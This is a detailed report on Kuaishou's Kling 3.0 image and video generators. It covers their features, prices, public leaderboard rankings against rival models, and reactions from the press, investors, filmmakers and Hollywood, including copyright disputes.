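Enlarging from 1K to 4K turns every pixel into sixteen. Ordinary software blends neighboring pixels, which enlarges the picture without adding detail. An AI upscaler generates plausible detail, such as skin pores or threads in a fabric. This often looks convincing, but the added detail can be wrong where only one answer is right, as with text. A shop sign 20 pixels wide is unreadable at 1K, so an upscaler may fill in the wrong letters. If the model generates the picture at 4K, the same sign is 80 pixels wide from the start, and the prompt can guide its lettering.

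Kling AI says Omni works in this second way, producing pixels "at full scale during the diffusion process" rather than stretching a smaller image. Kling AI's *Kling Image 3.0 Omni* (2026) likewise describes pixels generated at full scale "from the beginning of the process".

The price gives some reason to doubt this. Suppose the autoencoder shrinks each side eightfold and each patch covers two by two positions in the latent, which are common choices. A 1K picture then has 64 × 64 = 4,096 patches and a 4K picture has 256 × 256 = 65,536. That is 16 times as many patches and 256 times as many pairs for full attention to compare, yet a 4K picture costs only twice as much. Companies don't have to set prices in proportion to computation, and Kuaishou could have used a form of attention that needs less of it. But Kling-Omni, the video system of December 2025, generated at low resolution and then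 added detail with a second network. A similar design would explain why the 4K price is only double.

Such a network would contradict Kling AI's description, but it could do better than an outside upscaler because it could use the prompt and the references to add the right details. Users can confirm that the file is 4K, but they can't tell from the file alone how much of the detail was there before the last stage.

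### Image Series Mode

In the ordinary mode, either model can make up to nine pictures per request. According to Alibaba Cloud, these pictures share only a similar style, while a series keeps the same characters and scenes and continues a story. Omni makes four pictures per series unless the user chooses another number from two to nine or lets the model decide. *Generate Images with Omni* (2025), a guide from an outside developer service, lists the series mode for version 3.0 but not for Image O1.

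When the user supplies a single picture, the model takes the character and setting from it and generates what happens next. One example prompt from Kling AI is "Predict the next part of the story based on this image", followed by a request for six storyboard frames. This is useful for collecting ideas. But if the picture shows a woman from the front, the model also has to make up the back of her coat and keep it the same wherever she turns around.

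With several pictures, the user can specify more in advance, for example by adding a back view, a location and a sample of the style. The result doesn't have to be a story. In one example from Kling AI's API reference, the user combines two saved elements with two pictures and requests a cover for each subject in the style of one of the pictures. The model can also make a series from text alone, inventing the characters too.

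Kling AI says the characters and environment "remain identical" across a series but doesn't explain how. The model might generate all the pictures together, so that each can draw on the others, or make them one after another and use the earlier ones as references. If it makes them in sequence, a mistake in the second picture could carry over to the rest.

The Decoder's launch report listed a "continuous shooting mode" among Kling 3.0's features, which was almost certainly Image Series Mode. The announcement quoted by No Film School lists three image features: 4K output, a "new image series mode" and "more cinematic visuals". The Decoder lists the same three in the same order, but calls the second "continuous shooting mode". This may be a translation error, since The Decoder is a German outlet and the German word *Serienbildmodus* means a camera's burst mode. The phrase is misleading because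 a burst captures one moment many times within a second, while a series from Omni can move between scenes, such as from a street to a kitchen.

### From a storyboard to four clips

Suppose a user is planning a short film about a bicycle courier. The user uploads two photographs of the courier, from the front and the side, and one of a parcel, which uses three of the ten references. The user then asks for a series of four widescreen pictures at 2K, each to serve as the start frame of a five-second clip.

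| Picture | What it shows | What happens in the clip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wide shot: she stands by her bicycle in the rain with the parcel under her arm | She locks the bicycle and runs indoors |
| 2 | Medium shot: she is at the foot of a staircase, her coat dripping | She sees that the elevator is broken and starts to climb |
| 3 | Close-up: she is on the top floor, and one corner of the parcel is dented | She catches her breath and notices the dent |
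| 4 | Over her shoulder: a closed apartment door | She knocks, and an old man opens |

A start frame has to show the moment before the action. An ordinary storyboard would probably show the old man in the fourth picture, since his appearance is the point of the shot, but if the door is already open, the clip can't begin with her knocking. The user therefore needs to describe the opening of each shot in the prompt and leave the action for the video.

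Details also have to change at the right point in the series. Her face and clothes must stay the same and her coat must be wet throughout, but the dent in the parcel must not appear before the third picture. If the model leaves out the dent, the user can fix that picture alone with the prompt "Keep everything else unchanged, dent the upper left corner of the parcel".

For a 1080p clip, 2K is the sensible setting. Alibaba Cloud also gives 1,360 by 768 as an example picture size. This is probably the widescreen version of 1K, since it has about as many pixels as the 1K square, and it is smaller than the video's 1,920 by 1,080 frame. A 2K picture is large enough and costs the same as a 1K one. Most of the extra detail in a 4K picture would be lost in the clip.

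At API prices, the four pictures cost 4 × $0.028 = $0.112, assuming that Kling AI charges for a series by the picture. A five-second clip from Video 3.0 in professional mode with sound costs 5 × $0.168 = $0.84, and four clips cost $3.36, so a user could discard seven complete storyboards for less than the price of one failed clip. Alibaba Cloud says that generating an image usually takes one to two minutes.

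The user could also give all four pictures to Video 3.0 Omni as references and ask for a single clip with four shots. The rain and her breathing would then be on one continuous soundtrack, but the shots might not open on exactly the pictures the user approved. With four separate clips, each one opens on its approved picture, but the user has to smooth the sound at the cuts in an editing program.

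### How the image models ranked

Kuaishou advertised "exceptional realism" for its new image models. In independent voting, Image 3.0 Omni ranked in the middle of a large field, well behind the best image generators from the same months.

Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* ranks models by blind votes. Visitors see two pictures made from the same prompt, without the models' names, and choose the better one. The site converts the votes into Elo ratings, a system from chess. On the usual Elo scale, the chance that voters prefer model A to model B is

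*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*(B) − *R*(A)) / 400))

where *R* is a model's rating. Equal ratings give 50 percent, and a lead of 100 points gives 64 percent.

At the end of September 2026, Omni ranked 90th out of 165, with a rating of 915, a margin of error of 7 points and 4,279 samples. The table compares it with some models released between December 2025 and February 2026. We calculated the last column from the ratings.

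| Model | Released | Elo rating | Price per 1,000 pictures | Voters expected to prefer Kling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | February 2026 | 1124 | $67 | 23% |
| GPT Image 1.5 (OpenAI) | December 2025 | 1105 | $133 | 25% |
| Grok Imagine Image (SpaceXAI) | January 2026 | 1020 | $20 | 35% |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite (ByteDance) | February 2026 | 1009 | $35 | 37% |
| Recraft V4 (Recraft) | February 2026 | 983 | $40 | 40% |
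| Kling Image 3.0 Omni | February 2026 | 915 | $28 | – |
| GLM-Image (Z AI) | January 2026 | 889 | $50 | 54% |

Omni was cheaper than most of these models, but Grok's cost less and rated about 100 points higher. Kuaishou's own Kolors 2.1, from July 2025, also rated higher than Omni, at 943, for half the price. The gap is small but larger than the margins of error. Kolors 2.1 costs the same as Kling's Image 2.1 and may be the same model under another name, in which case voters preferred Kling's older model to Omni.

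These votes cover only pictures made from text, so they don't measure how well the models handle references or series. The listed prices are for pictures of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. If voters saw pictures of that size, the votes don't measure 4K quality either.

Editing is closer to what Kuaishou designed the models for, but Omni's result there was also modest. In a version of Artificial Analysis' *Image Editing Leaderboard* from May 2026 or later, Omni ranked 58th with a rating of 956. OpenAI's GPT Image 1, which is ten months older, had 982, so voters would prefer Omni's edit about 46 percent of the time. LLM Stats' *Best AI Image Editor* includes Omni among its leading editors, but praises its "strong physics and motion", which are qualities of a video model.

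Image 3.0 itself is missing from the text-to-image leaderboard, and researchers have mostly tested its predecessor. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), which uses an AI judge to score pictures from 1,000 prompts, compared 18 generators in May, and the only Kling model it included was Image 2.1. A table in *LLaDA-Image* (2026), apparently based on the same benchmark, gives that model 48.26 points overall, against 64.69 for OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and 57.22 for Seedream 5.0. These scores don't show how well version 3.0 performs. There also appears to be no independent test of Image Series Mode, so users can't look up how often a character like the courier would have the same face in all four pictures.

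## Rival generators and public rankings in early 2026

Kuaishou announced Kling 3.0 without comparing it to any competitor. Between February and April 2026, the best-known alternatives were Google's Veo 3.1, OpenAI's Sora 2, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Runway's Gen-4.5. Early outside evidence on how Kling 3.0 compared with them came from websites where people vote on pairs of clips.

### What the other models offered

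Google's *Generate videos with Veo 3.1 in Gemini API* describes a model for eight-second clips with sound. OpenAI's *Sora 2* and *Sora 2 Pro* cover a cheaper and a better version of the same generator, and Neowin's *OpenAI makes Sora 2 models available to developers via API* gives the maximum length at the API's launch. WaveSpeed's *Best AI Video Generator 2026*, a vendor's comparison from May 2026, lists a longer maximum of 25 seconds for Sora 2. ByteDance published the limits of its model in *Seedance 2.0*. The table shows what the makers offered in early 2026, with the month in brackets where a price dates from later in the year.

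| | Kling 3.0 | Veo 3.1 | Sora 2 | Seedance 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip length | 3–15 s | 8 s, extendable | Up to 12 s at API launch; up to 25 s listed in May | 4–15 s |
| Resolution | 720p, 1080p | 720p, 1080p, 4K | 720p; Pro up to 1080p | 480p, 720p |
| Sound | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in stereo |
| References | Omni: 7 images or elements, or 4 with a video | 3 images | Image input, no video input at API launch | 9 images, 3 videos, 3 sound clips |
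| Control over shots | Up to 6, each with its own length and content | Through the prompt | Through the prompt | Through the prompt, including written storyboards |
| API price per second | $0.168 at 1080p with sound (May) | $0.40 (June) | $0.10; Pro $0.30 to $0.70 | $0.15 at 720p (August) |
| Availability | Ultra subscribers first, from February 4 | Google's API | OpenAI's API, until September 24, 2026 | In China from early February |

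A 15-second scene at 1080p cost $2.52 through Kling's API, at $0.168 per second. The same length cost $10.50 with Sora 2 Pro and $6.00 with Veo 3.1, though Veo 3.1 needed more than one generation to make it. Sora 2's basic version cost $1.50 but was limited to 720p.

Veo users could extend a clip well beyond 15 seconds, to a minute or more according to Google's *Introducing Veo 3.1 and new creative capabilities in the Gemini API*. Each extension starts from the last second of the previous clip, so anything that left the frame before then can be lost.

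Seedance 2.0 was the closest match to Kling 3.0. Both made 15-second clips with several shots. Seedance accepted more kinds of reference material at once, including sound clips, while Kling offered a higher resolution and separate settings for each shot. Outside China, availability probably mattered more than these differences. Artificial Analysis, which runs the image rankings discussed earlier, still listed no API for Seedance 2.0 in June. ByteDance had added the model to its editing app CapCut by the time *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* appeared.

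Runway's Gen-4.5 competed mainly on visual quality. Its launch publicity advertised first place in Artificial Analysis' text-to-video ranking, with a rating of 1,247, according to Cliprise (2026), a company that sells access to video models. That ranking covered silent clips. Artificial Analysis' June ranking of models with sound includes no Runway models.

### How votes become a rating

As in the image rankings, viewers choose between two unlabeled results for the same prompt. The site must combine thousands of these choices into a single list, even though many pairs of models have rarely been compared directly.

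Artificial Analysis' *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology* names the Bradley-Terry model as its method. It gives every generator a strength *s* and assumes that the chance of A beating B is

*P* = *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

Setting *R* = 400 · log₁₀(*s*) turns this into the Elo formula used in the image rankings. If A leads B by 50 points, *P* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−50/400)) ≈ 1 / 1.75, or 57%, so viewers would still prefer B in about three of every seven comparisons.

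The site chooses the ratings that make the recorded votes as probable as possible. If A wins 57% of its votes against B, and B wins 57% against C, then A is rated 50 points above B and 100 above C. The formula therefore predicts that A would win 64% of votes against C, even if nobody has compared the two. This prediction is reliable only if voters' preferences fit a single scale. If A makes the best landscapes and C the best dialogue, a single rating for each model can't show how the result depends on the prompts.

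Only the differences between ratings are meaningful, so the site has to set one model's rating arbitrarily. In the rankings for video with sound up to August 2026, Seedance 1.5 Pro was rated exactly 1,000.

The number of votes determines the margin of error. A share measured from *n* votes between equal models has a standard error of 0.5/√*n*, and near 50% each rating point shifts the expected share by 0.00144. Dividing the first by the second and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about

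680 / √*n* points

Kling 3.0 had 5,825 votes in June. For that many votes, the formula gives a margin of error of 8.9 points, which matches the rounded figure of 9 that Artificial Analysis published. Halving the margin would take four times as many votes.

### Kling 3.0's place before and after Seedance 2.0

xAI's Grok Imagine 1.0, released in January, entered the silent text-to-video ranking in first place, ahead of Gen-4.5, Kling 2.5 Turbo and Veo 3.1, according to *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator*. GlobePRwire's *When Kling 3.0 Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that Kling 3.0 then took the lead in February with 1,240 points. That text is a promotional release for competing products and a weak source, but the rating is plausible because Magic Hour (2026), another vendor, copied a nearly identical 1,241 from Artificial Analysis on April 6.

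Only ratings from the same day are comparable, because ratings shift as new models join and collect votes. Gen-4.5's advertised 1,247 was higher than either figure, but that doesn't mean viewers preferred it to Kling 3.0.

Seedance 2.0 was available in China from early February, but the rankings took longer to include it. Asia Society's *Cinematic Sovereignty*, an essay on Chinese video models and American influence, said the model was too new to be fully represented on Artificial Analysis. By April 6, Seedance 2.0 led the ranking for silent video with 1,274 points, 33 more than Kling 3.0, which had fallen to third behind Skywork's SkyReels V4. With that lead, Seedance would be expected to win 55% of votes against Kling. Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 soon overtook both Seedance and Kling.

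Two Kling ratings circulated in May. Reka's *Where models stand* gives 1,248 without sound, and WaveSpeed gives 1,097 with sound. The ratings are for different models, Video 3.0 and Video 3.0 Omni, and come from separate rankings with separate scales, so the 151-point difference doesn't measure the effect of adding sound.

Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* shows the original ranking as of June. The last column contains values calculated from the ratings with the Elo formula.

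| Model | Rating with sound | Expected votes against Kling 3.0 Omni |
|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 (720p) | 1,211 ± 9 | 66% |
| HappyHorse-1.0 | 1,211 ± 10 | 66% |
| Kling 3.0 Omni (1080p) | 1,099 ± 9 | – |
| Veo 3.1 | 1,094 ± 9 | 49% |
| Kling Video 3.0 (1080p) | 1,093 ± 9 | 49% |
| Sora 2 | 1,080 ± 9 | 47% |
| Sora 2 Pro | 1,072 ± 9 | 46% |
| Kling 2.6 Pro | 982 ± 9 | 34% |

Kling 3.0 Omni and Veo 3.1 were effectively tied. Veo was three points ahead in WaveSpeed's May figures and five points behind by June. With a margin of error of 9 points on each rating, the difference between them has a margin of about 13, so both leads are within the margin of error.

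The improvement over Kling 2.6 is much clearer. Video 3.0 rated 111 points higher, a large gain in two months, but ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 led Omni by almost exactly the same margin.

For developers, Kling 3.0 Omni was the highest-rated model in the table with a price, because Artificial Analysis listed no API for Seedance 2.0 and marked HappyHorse's as "coming soon". The listed price was misleading, though. In June, the table gave $20.16 per minute for Video 3.0 at 1080p, twice the $10.08 that follows from Kling AI's own rate of $0.168 per second. *Kling 3.0 Omni 1080p (Pro) Quality, Generation Time & Price Analysis* shows that Artificial Analysis measured Kling's speed through fal.ai, which resells access to other companies' models. The higher price may have come from there too. By October, the table showed $10.08.

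The June data also contain a clue about why Seedance 2.0 did so well. Artificial Analysis ran one ranking without sound and one with it, and the leads over Video 3.0 at 1080p differ between them:

| Model | Lead without sound | Lead with sound |
|---|---|---|
| HappyHorse-1.0 | 107 | 118 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 23 | 118 |
| Grok Imagine | −17 | −15 |

Sound hardly changed Kling's gap with HappyHorse and Grok, but it raised the preference for Seedance over Kling from 53% to 66%. The two rankings may have used different prompts, but that would probably have moved the other gaps too. Much of Seedance's advantage over Kling therefore seems to come from its sound. This fits the results from *CAST-Bench*, where Kling often left out sounds the prompt had requested.

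Generating at 1080p instead of 720p raised Kling's ratings only slightly, by six points for Video 3.0 and 18 for Omni. Seedance 2.0 shared first place at 720p.

### The other Arena, and a missing model

The second large ranking comes from Arena, a site that researchers from the University of California, Berkeley created to compare chatbots. On March 6, 2026, Arena ranked Google's best model first, at 1,381 ± 16, and OpenAI's best fourth, at 1,367 ± 9. CodeSOTA (2026), which tracks such results, identifies the models as Veo 3.1 with audio and Sora 2 Pro.

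Seedance 2.0 then entered far above them. On April 8 it had 1,450 ± 15 points, 79 more than Veo 3.1, a lead that predicts it would win 61% of votes between the two. The site marked this result as preliminary because it came from only 2,702 votes, but later votes supported it. In Arena's ranking of May 12, 2026, ByteDance's leading model had 1,457 ± 9 points after 22,185 votes, and Alibaba was second with 1,435.

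Kling 3.0 had most likely not joined Arena's ranking by May. Kling's best entry that month, 19th with 1,221 points, was probably an older model. In March, CodeSOTA had counted four Kling models and named 2.5 Turbo as the best of them, with the same rating of 1,221. Kling still had four entries in May. Arena's list had grown from 37 models to 39, but both additions were new leaders from ByteDance and Alibaba.

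Omni did appear in Arena's separate ranking for video editing, which opened in March. VO3 AI's *2026's Top 2 AI Video Models Revealed* (2026), a vendor's blog post, put "Kling-o3-pro" second behind Grok Imagine. That was a good result in the kind of work Kuaishou had designed Omni for, though the post came out the day the ranking opened.

Arena's list is also hard to interpret because it mixes silent clips with clips that have sound. Arena (2026) warns users that the audio may vary from one generation to the next. In May, 79 points separated 12th place from 13th, and the models known to be above that gap, such as Veo 3.1, Sora 2 and Wan 2.6, can all generate sound. Viewers may have preferred their clips because they had sound.

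### By October: 18th, with no loss of quality

Kling's customers mostly start from an image, so the image-to-video rankings are more relevant to them. In August, Video 3.0 at 1080p ranked 13th on Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, with 1,072 ± 6 points. Seedance 2.0 led with 1,191. Nine of the 12 models above Kling had come out after it, including MiniMax H3, Google's Gemini Omni Flash and a new version of Grok Imagine.

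The newest ranking to include Kling 3.0 is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, from October 2026. It covers 23 models, with Omni 17th at 1,004 ± 17 and Video 3.0 18th at 1,000. Artificial Analysis had started a new scale and fixed Video 3.0's score at 1,000, so the change from 1,072 in August to 1,000 in October is not a decline.

Seedance 2.0, a rival from the spring, led Video 3.0 by 119 points in August and 121 in October. Kling 3.0 was about as good as before relative to its spring rivals, but newer models had pushed it down the list. MiniMax H3 ranked first with a score of 1,140 ± 16, which predicts that it would win 69% of votes against Video 3.0. It also cost less than half as much, at $4.80 per minute compared with $10.08.

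IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena votes, listed the highest-ranked Chinese models in mid-November as ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and 2.5, in sixth and seventh place, and Alibaba's Wan 3.0, in eighth.

### What the votes leave out

Kling 3.0's main selling points were long clips, planned cuts and consistent characters. These features counted for little in the public rankings because of the clips the rankings used and the material they allowed.

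Arena's voters write their own prompts and typically see clips of five to eight seconds. They can upload one image, but can't choose which frame it should become. They get only two generations a day and may wait ten minutes for each, so they have little chance to try out a six-shot script. Their votes don't test saved elements, bound voices or 15-second scenes.

Artificial Analysis uses a fixed set of prompts and a stricter procedure. In the late-2026 version of its method, screened evaluators compare ten-second clips, must play each for at least eight seconds, and use headphones when there is sound. About one comparison in five is a check with an obvious answer, and evaluators who fail these checks lose all their votes from that session. Votes from the general public don't count. The prompts are fairly demanding and cover ten capabilities equally, including storytelling across several scenes,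 which includes whether characters keep their identity between shots.

About nine tenths of the text-to-video comparisons still cover other things, and the models receive either text alone or text and a single starting image. No ranking in this series lets a user supply a front view, a profile and a costume for the same character, so voters would never see the benefit of Omni accepting seven references when Veo 3.1 accepted only three.

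A vote also records which clip someone preferred, but not by how much. A win for slightly warmer light counts the same as a win over a clip with a melted hand. The ratings would look the same whether both clips were unusable or both were good enough. For someone who pays 180 credits per attempt, the number of attempts needed to get a usable clip matters more than a few Elo points. The votes also compare single clips, so they can't show whether a character's face will stay the same from one clip to the next.

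Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites research suggesting that a model may rank high on Arena partly because its developer adapted it to the site. The passage is about Arena in general and gives no evidence about Kling or Seedance.

Small rankings can contradict large ones. In June, LLM Stats' *Best AI for Video Generation in 2026* (2026) put Kling 3.0 first with a score of 2,031, followed by LTX-2 Fast with 1,930. In Artificial Analysis' ranking with sound from the same month, LTX-2 Fast was 21st of 23, and the formula predicts that it would get only 28% of the votes against Video 3.0. Kling's first place on LLM Stats is therefore poor evidence that it was the best generator available. Its place just behind Seedance 2.0 and HappyHorse is better supported, because it rests on thousands of votes for each model.

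## How the press, investors and the film industry reacted

Only Ultra subscribers could use Kling 3.0 at first, so most journalists based their first articles on Kuaishou's announcement and demonstration clips. Filmmakers who tried the model liked the control it gave them over shots and characters, but faces still drifted and good results took many attempts. Hollywood's studios and actors' union protested against AI video in the same month, but their target was ByteDance's Seedance 2.0.

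### The first articles

TestingCatalog wrote about Kling 3.0 before its release and stressed that one system would replace several separate tools. On February 5, ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, presented the model as a rival to OpenAI's Sora and spent much of its article on Sora's problems. Downloads of the Sora app had fallen 32% from November to December 2025 and kept falling in January. Kling 3.0 came out in February, so it can't have caused this decline. ForkLog credited the model in its headline with mastering complex video editing, but the article described only what Kuaishou had announced.

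On February 6, Malaysia's national news agency, Bernama, published an article that was largely a shortened press release. *Kuaishou Launches Kling AI 3.0 Models, Elevating AI Video Creation* (2026) attributes the list of features to Kuaishou but ends by calling the model "an intelligent creative partner that understands artistic intent", without indicating that this is also advertising.

The Decoder was more careful, putting the slogan "all-in-one creative engine" in quotation marks and pointing out that Kuaishou had given no details about API access and no technical documentation. It referred readers to the YouTube channel Theoretically Media for impressions of the model in use. No Film School, a website for independent filmmakers, was less welcoming and announced the release under a headline about "Slop Wars", "slop" being a common insult for mass-produced AI content.

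Journalists could run their own tests once access widened. On September 30, 雷峰网's *实测 Seedance 2.5 vs 可灵 3.0，谁能让我们无痛当上视频导演？* compared Kling 3.0 with ByteDance's newer Seedance 2.5 and found a gap in workflow as well as picture quality.

### Citi's target price

The American bank Citi responded by raising its target price for Kuaishou's shares by 8%, from HK$88 to HK$95. A target price is an analyst's estimate of what a share will be worth, usually in a year. It covers the whole company, and Kling brought in only 0.7% of Kuaishou's revenue in 2025. If Citi raised the target because of Kling alone, it was counting on Kling's future growth.

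The South China Morning Post reported that Kling's revenue rose by 300% in the first quarter of 2026, while Kuaishou's profit fell 26% from a year earlier to 3.4 billion yuan, which was still above forecasts. Cheng Yixiao, Kuaishou's chief executive, told investors that companies and individual users had both driven Kling's growth.

### Filmmakers and their ties to Kling

Some of the early praise came from people who work with Kuaishou. On February 5, Kling AI promoted a mockumentary by Simon Meyer, whom it calls a "Creative Partner", as "one giant leap for AI video generation". Its user guides include scripts by the filmmakers Dave Clark and Nigel Watson. Its page for the 3.0 models has a five-star review by PJ Ace, who praises the platform's ease of use and quality in work for large companies, television and musicians. The clips show what skilled people can make with the model, but Kuaishou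 selected them and left out the failed attempts.

Other reviewers' ties to the company were less obvious. In *What's New With 3.0?*, the creator jerrodlew mentions a "launch video" but doesn't say whether Kuaishou commissioned it. jerrodlew recommends Custom Multi-Shot for showing the scene in a start frame from new angles, and Omni's image model for making extra views of a character. The newsletter reports no failures and carries a discount code for Runway, a Kling competitor.

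302.AI sells access to AI models and benefits from customers' interest in them, but its review, *Kling O3实测*, found faults as well as strengths in Omni. The model did very well at camera work and acting, and some results could pass for real footage. It did less well at reproducing a requested visual style and generating music, and it made visible errors in fast movement, which Kuaishou had presented as a strength of the first Kling.

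The filmmaker Khalil, who writes the newsletter *AI for Real Life* and mentions no tie to Kuaishou, used the model for a week on client and personal projects. Generation was slow, and Khalil often had to adjust a prompt and try again. Details drifted, multi-shot generation was unpredictable, and the prompt had to spell out the dialogue, but occasionally the model produced an excellent shot. Khalil saw Omni's elements as the real advance, because working with them felt more like directing than prompting.

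*Kling 3.0 Review*, by the online AI filmmaking school Curious Refuge, covers more functions and doesn't mention a connection with Kuaishou. The reviewers gave Kling 3.0 a score of 8.1 out of 10, their highest for any video model up to then, mainly because it animated images so well, though they liked its other functions less.

| Function | What worked | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-shot | Close-ups with a fixed camera | Colors often shifted at cuts; professional results took many attempts |
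| Lip synchronization | Usable with extra time and money | Lips did not always match the words |
| Copying a person from footage | – | The face often drifted, and the lips were inconsistent |
| Editing footage with Omni | Some changes to the color of clothes | Fake-looking rain; distorted characters when the scene moved to another era |
| Still images | A cinematic look | Plastic-looking skin, soft detail in extreme close-ups, confused lettering |
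| Image editing | Removing an object | The reviewers preferred Google's Nano Banana Pro |

Curious Refuge advised readers to use Omni's editing for trying out ideas, not for final shots. That contradicts 心月's launch article, which called Omni's output ready for professional use. Curious Refuge's complaint about faces is easier to believe because Khalil also noticed drift and *MSBench* measured low face consistency, though that test used no references.

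Khalil and Curious Refuge disagreed about how useful the character functions were, perhaps partly because Curious Refuge tried to copy a real person. Viewers can compare a copy with the original, but they can only check whether an invented character looks the same from shot to shot.

### Which productions used version 3.0

Film and series producers rarely say which version of Kling they used. Some well-known examples predate 3.0. Screen Daily described nine short films from December 2024, made with the director Jia Zhangke and others, and *Loading…*, a seven-part series from July 2025 with 200 million YouTube views.

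Only the 3.0 series could make 4K video until version 4.0 came out, so a production that used Kling's 4K mode before then must have used 3.0 for at least some shots. openPR's *Global Filmmakers Are Leveraging Kling AI to Push the Boundaries of Storytelling* (2026), a press release about a panel that Kling held at the Cannes film market in May, links three productions to that mode. The table also lists *House of David*, an American biblical series that the release also promotes.

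| Production | What Kling generated | Version |
|---|---|---|
| *House of David*, seasons 1 and 2 | An unknown share of about 70 AI shots in the first season and 400 in the second | Earlier than 3.0 |
| *The Old Stories: Moses* | Water and waves for the parting of the Red Sea, together with Luma AI | Probably 3.0 for some shots |
| *Raphael* | Shots throughout a South Korean feature made entirely with AI | Several, beginning with 1.0 in 2024 |
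| *Born of the Tide* | Dragon boat races, explosions at a fish market, battles in the mountains | Probably 3.0, perhaps also 4.0 |

According to the press release, Kling generated "the vast majority" of *House of David*'s "production shots". This can only refer to the AI shots, since the first season had just 72 AI shots. The team also used Midjourney, Magnific, Topaz and Runway, mxdwn reports. Jon Erwin, the series' writer and producer, says in the release that the series cost a third of what studios had told him it would. Both seasons came out in 2025, before Kling 3.0, so that version did not contribute to the saving.

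The Red Sea scene in *Moses* is the best documented. The Miami Herald's *Why 'House of David' director thinks AI can save Hollywood jobs* reports that Erwin's team wrote prompts for 18 versions of the parting sea and discarded those that didn't work. Generating the water took less than an hour, instead of the weeks that traditional methods take. The crew then showed a tidal wave on a 360-degree wall of LED screens so that Ben Kingsley, who plays Moses, could react to it on set. The article names Kling and Luma but doesn't specify which made which wave.

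The critic Joseph Holmes disliked the result. He wrote in Religion Unplugged's *The Old Stories* that the AI was too often obvious, and that trying to work out which people were real distracted him from the performances. He doesn't mention Kling, and the production used AI to generate its sets, crowds and effects, so his criticism applies to the series as a whole.

In the press release, Eekjun Yang, the director of *Raphael*, praised Kling's emotional expression and called 4K essential for cinemas. He also said he had little choice about using AI, because investors would not fund an unknown director's first feature.

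At Kling's own event, Wei Li, who directed *Born of the Tide*, praised Kling for keeping the colors he intended and for its waves and torrential rain. Curious Refuge had complained about shifting colors and fake-looking rain. Both may be right, because Li was making an animated film and the bad rain appeared when Omni edited existing footage.

His team relied on the model less than Kling's advertising might suggest. Mtime's *AI长片疍家风云首映，曹汉称AI技术节省制作时间* (2026) reported on December 4 that co-director Cao Han said at the premiere that AI had saved a great deal of time compared with computer animation. But artists first drew the character concepts by hand, and the directors drew storyboards for most of the film and used 3D layouts to fix the composition before AI filled in the picture. The directors chose the framing themselves, although Kling 3.0 has an automatic multi-shot mode for this.

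Kuaishou continued to court the industry after Cannes. On September 10, it held a forum on "coherent, controllable" film production at the Toronto festival's first official content market, according to 中金在线's *可灵AI亮相TIFF首届官方内容市场 AI开始进入影视开发与制作决策流程* (2026).

### Hollywood's protests against Seedance

Soon after ByteDance released Seedance 2.0 in February, users shared clips of film stars and studio characters. One showed Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt. Rhett Reese, a writer of the *Deadpool* films, reposted it on February 11 and commented, "It's likely over for us", as TechRadar's *'This is unacceptable'* reported. The next day the Motion Picture Association (2026), which represents the major Hollywood studios, accused Seedance of using American copyrighted works without permission "on a massive scale". The actors' union SAG-AFTRA condemned the use of its members' voices and likenesses, according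 to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Condemns ‘Unacceptable’ Seedance 2.0 AI Videos*.

Disney, Warner Bros. Discovery, Paramount Skydance, Netflix and Sony Pictures then sent ByteDance cease-and-desist letters. The Motion Picture Association sent its own on February 20, its first to a major AI company, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026). ByteDance replied that it respects intellectual property.

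Studios and unions do not appear to have made any comparable statement about Kling 3.0, though this does not mean that they approved of it. The content of the clips may be one reason. No Film School's *MPA Calls out Seedance 2.0 for Its Unauthorized Use of Copyrighted Works* (2026) described Seedance's videos as "on another level in terms of copyright infringement" compared with those from Sora or Kling. Fewer people could also use Kling 3.0 in its first days, which would have limited the number of clips that studios noticed.

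Other complaints concern AI in general. Kane Parsons, the director of *Backrooms*, called AI "cultural and economic rot", according to Religion Unplugged. In March, Swezey (2026) reported in *Actors union is bargaining for 'Tilly tax' on AI film characters* that the actors' union wanted a charge on AI characters. The "Tilly tax" is named after Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress". Such a charge would affect American productions that used Kling for their characters, but Kling was not the reason for it.

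The fear of losing jobs is closer to how Kling is actually used. The palace set for *Moses* had room for 20 extras, and AI added hundreds more. Erwin told the Miami Herald that nobody would have made the series without AI, so AI had not taken those jobs from anyone. He refuses to replace actors in speaking roles. At a conference covered in TheWrap's *Hollywood’s AI Appetite Has Sped Up*, he answered people worried about their jobs in Los Angeles with "What jobs?" He argues that cheaper productions will bring work back to the city.

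Erwin's argument is plausible for *Moses*, which Amazon approved after he showed a trailer made entirely with AI, but it doesn't apply to a production that now hires fewer extras and that a studio would have paid for anyway.

### Copyright

Kuaishou has not published the sources of Kling 3.0's training data. No Film School says AI video companies are clearly using artists' work for training, but it gives no evidence about Kling in particular.

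Copyright holders can also sue over what a model produces. Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025) describes three lawsuits in which studios concentrated on the output of the image generator Midjourney and the Chinese company MiniMax. This evidence is easier to collect, because lawyers can show a judge a generated picture of a famous character without first finding out what was in the training data. Kuaishou was not a defendant, but the suit against MiniMax shows that American studios will pursue Chinese developers. Kling AI's own image guide suggests Marvel and Pixar styles, which would not help Kuaishou in such a case.

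Chinese courts have been more favorable to AI platforms. Ma, Xu and Wu (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, report that courts in three regions do not hold a platform directly liable when a user uploads the material, writes the prompt and publishes an infringing result. The courts also don't require platforms to check prompts in advance. They reason that the platform doesn't supply the infringing material and can't control what the user generates. That reasoning is weaker when a user types only a cartoon hero's name instead of uploading a picture of the hero as an element, because the model must then have learned the character's appearance from its training data.

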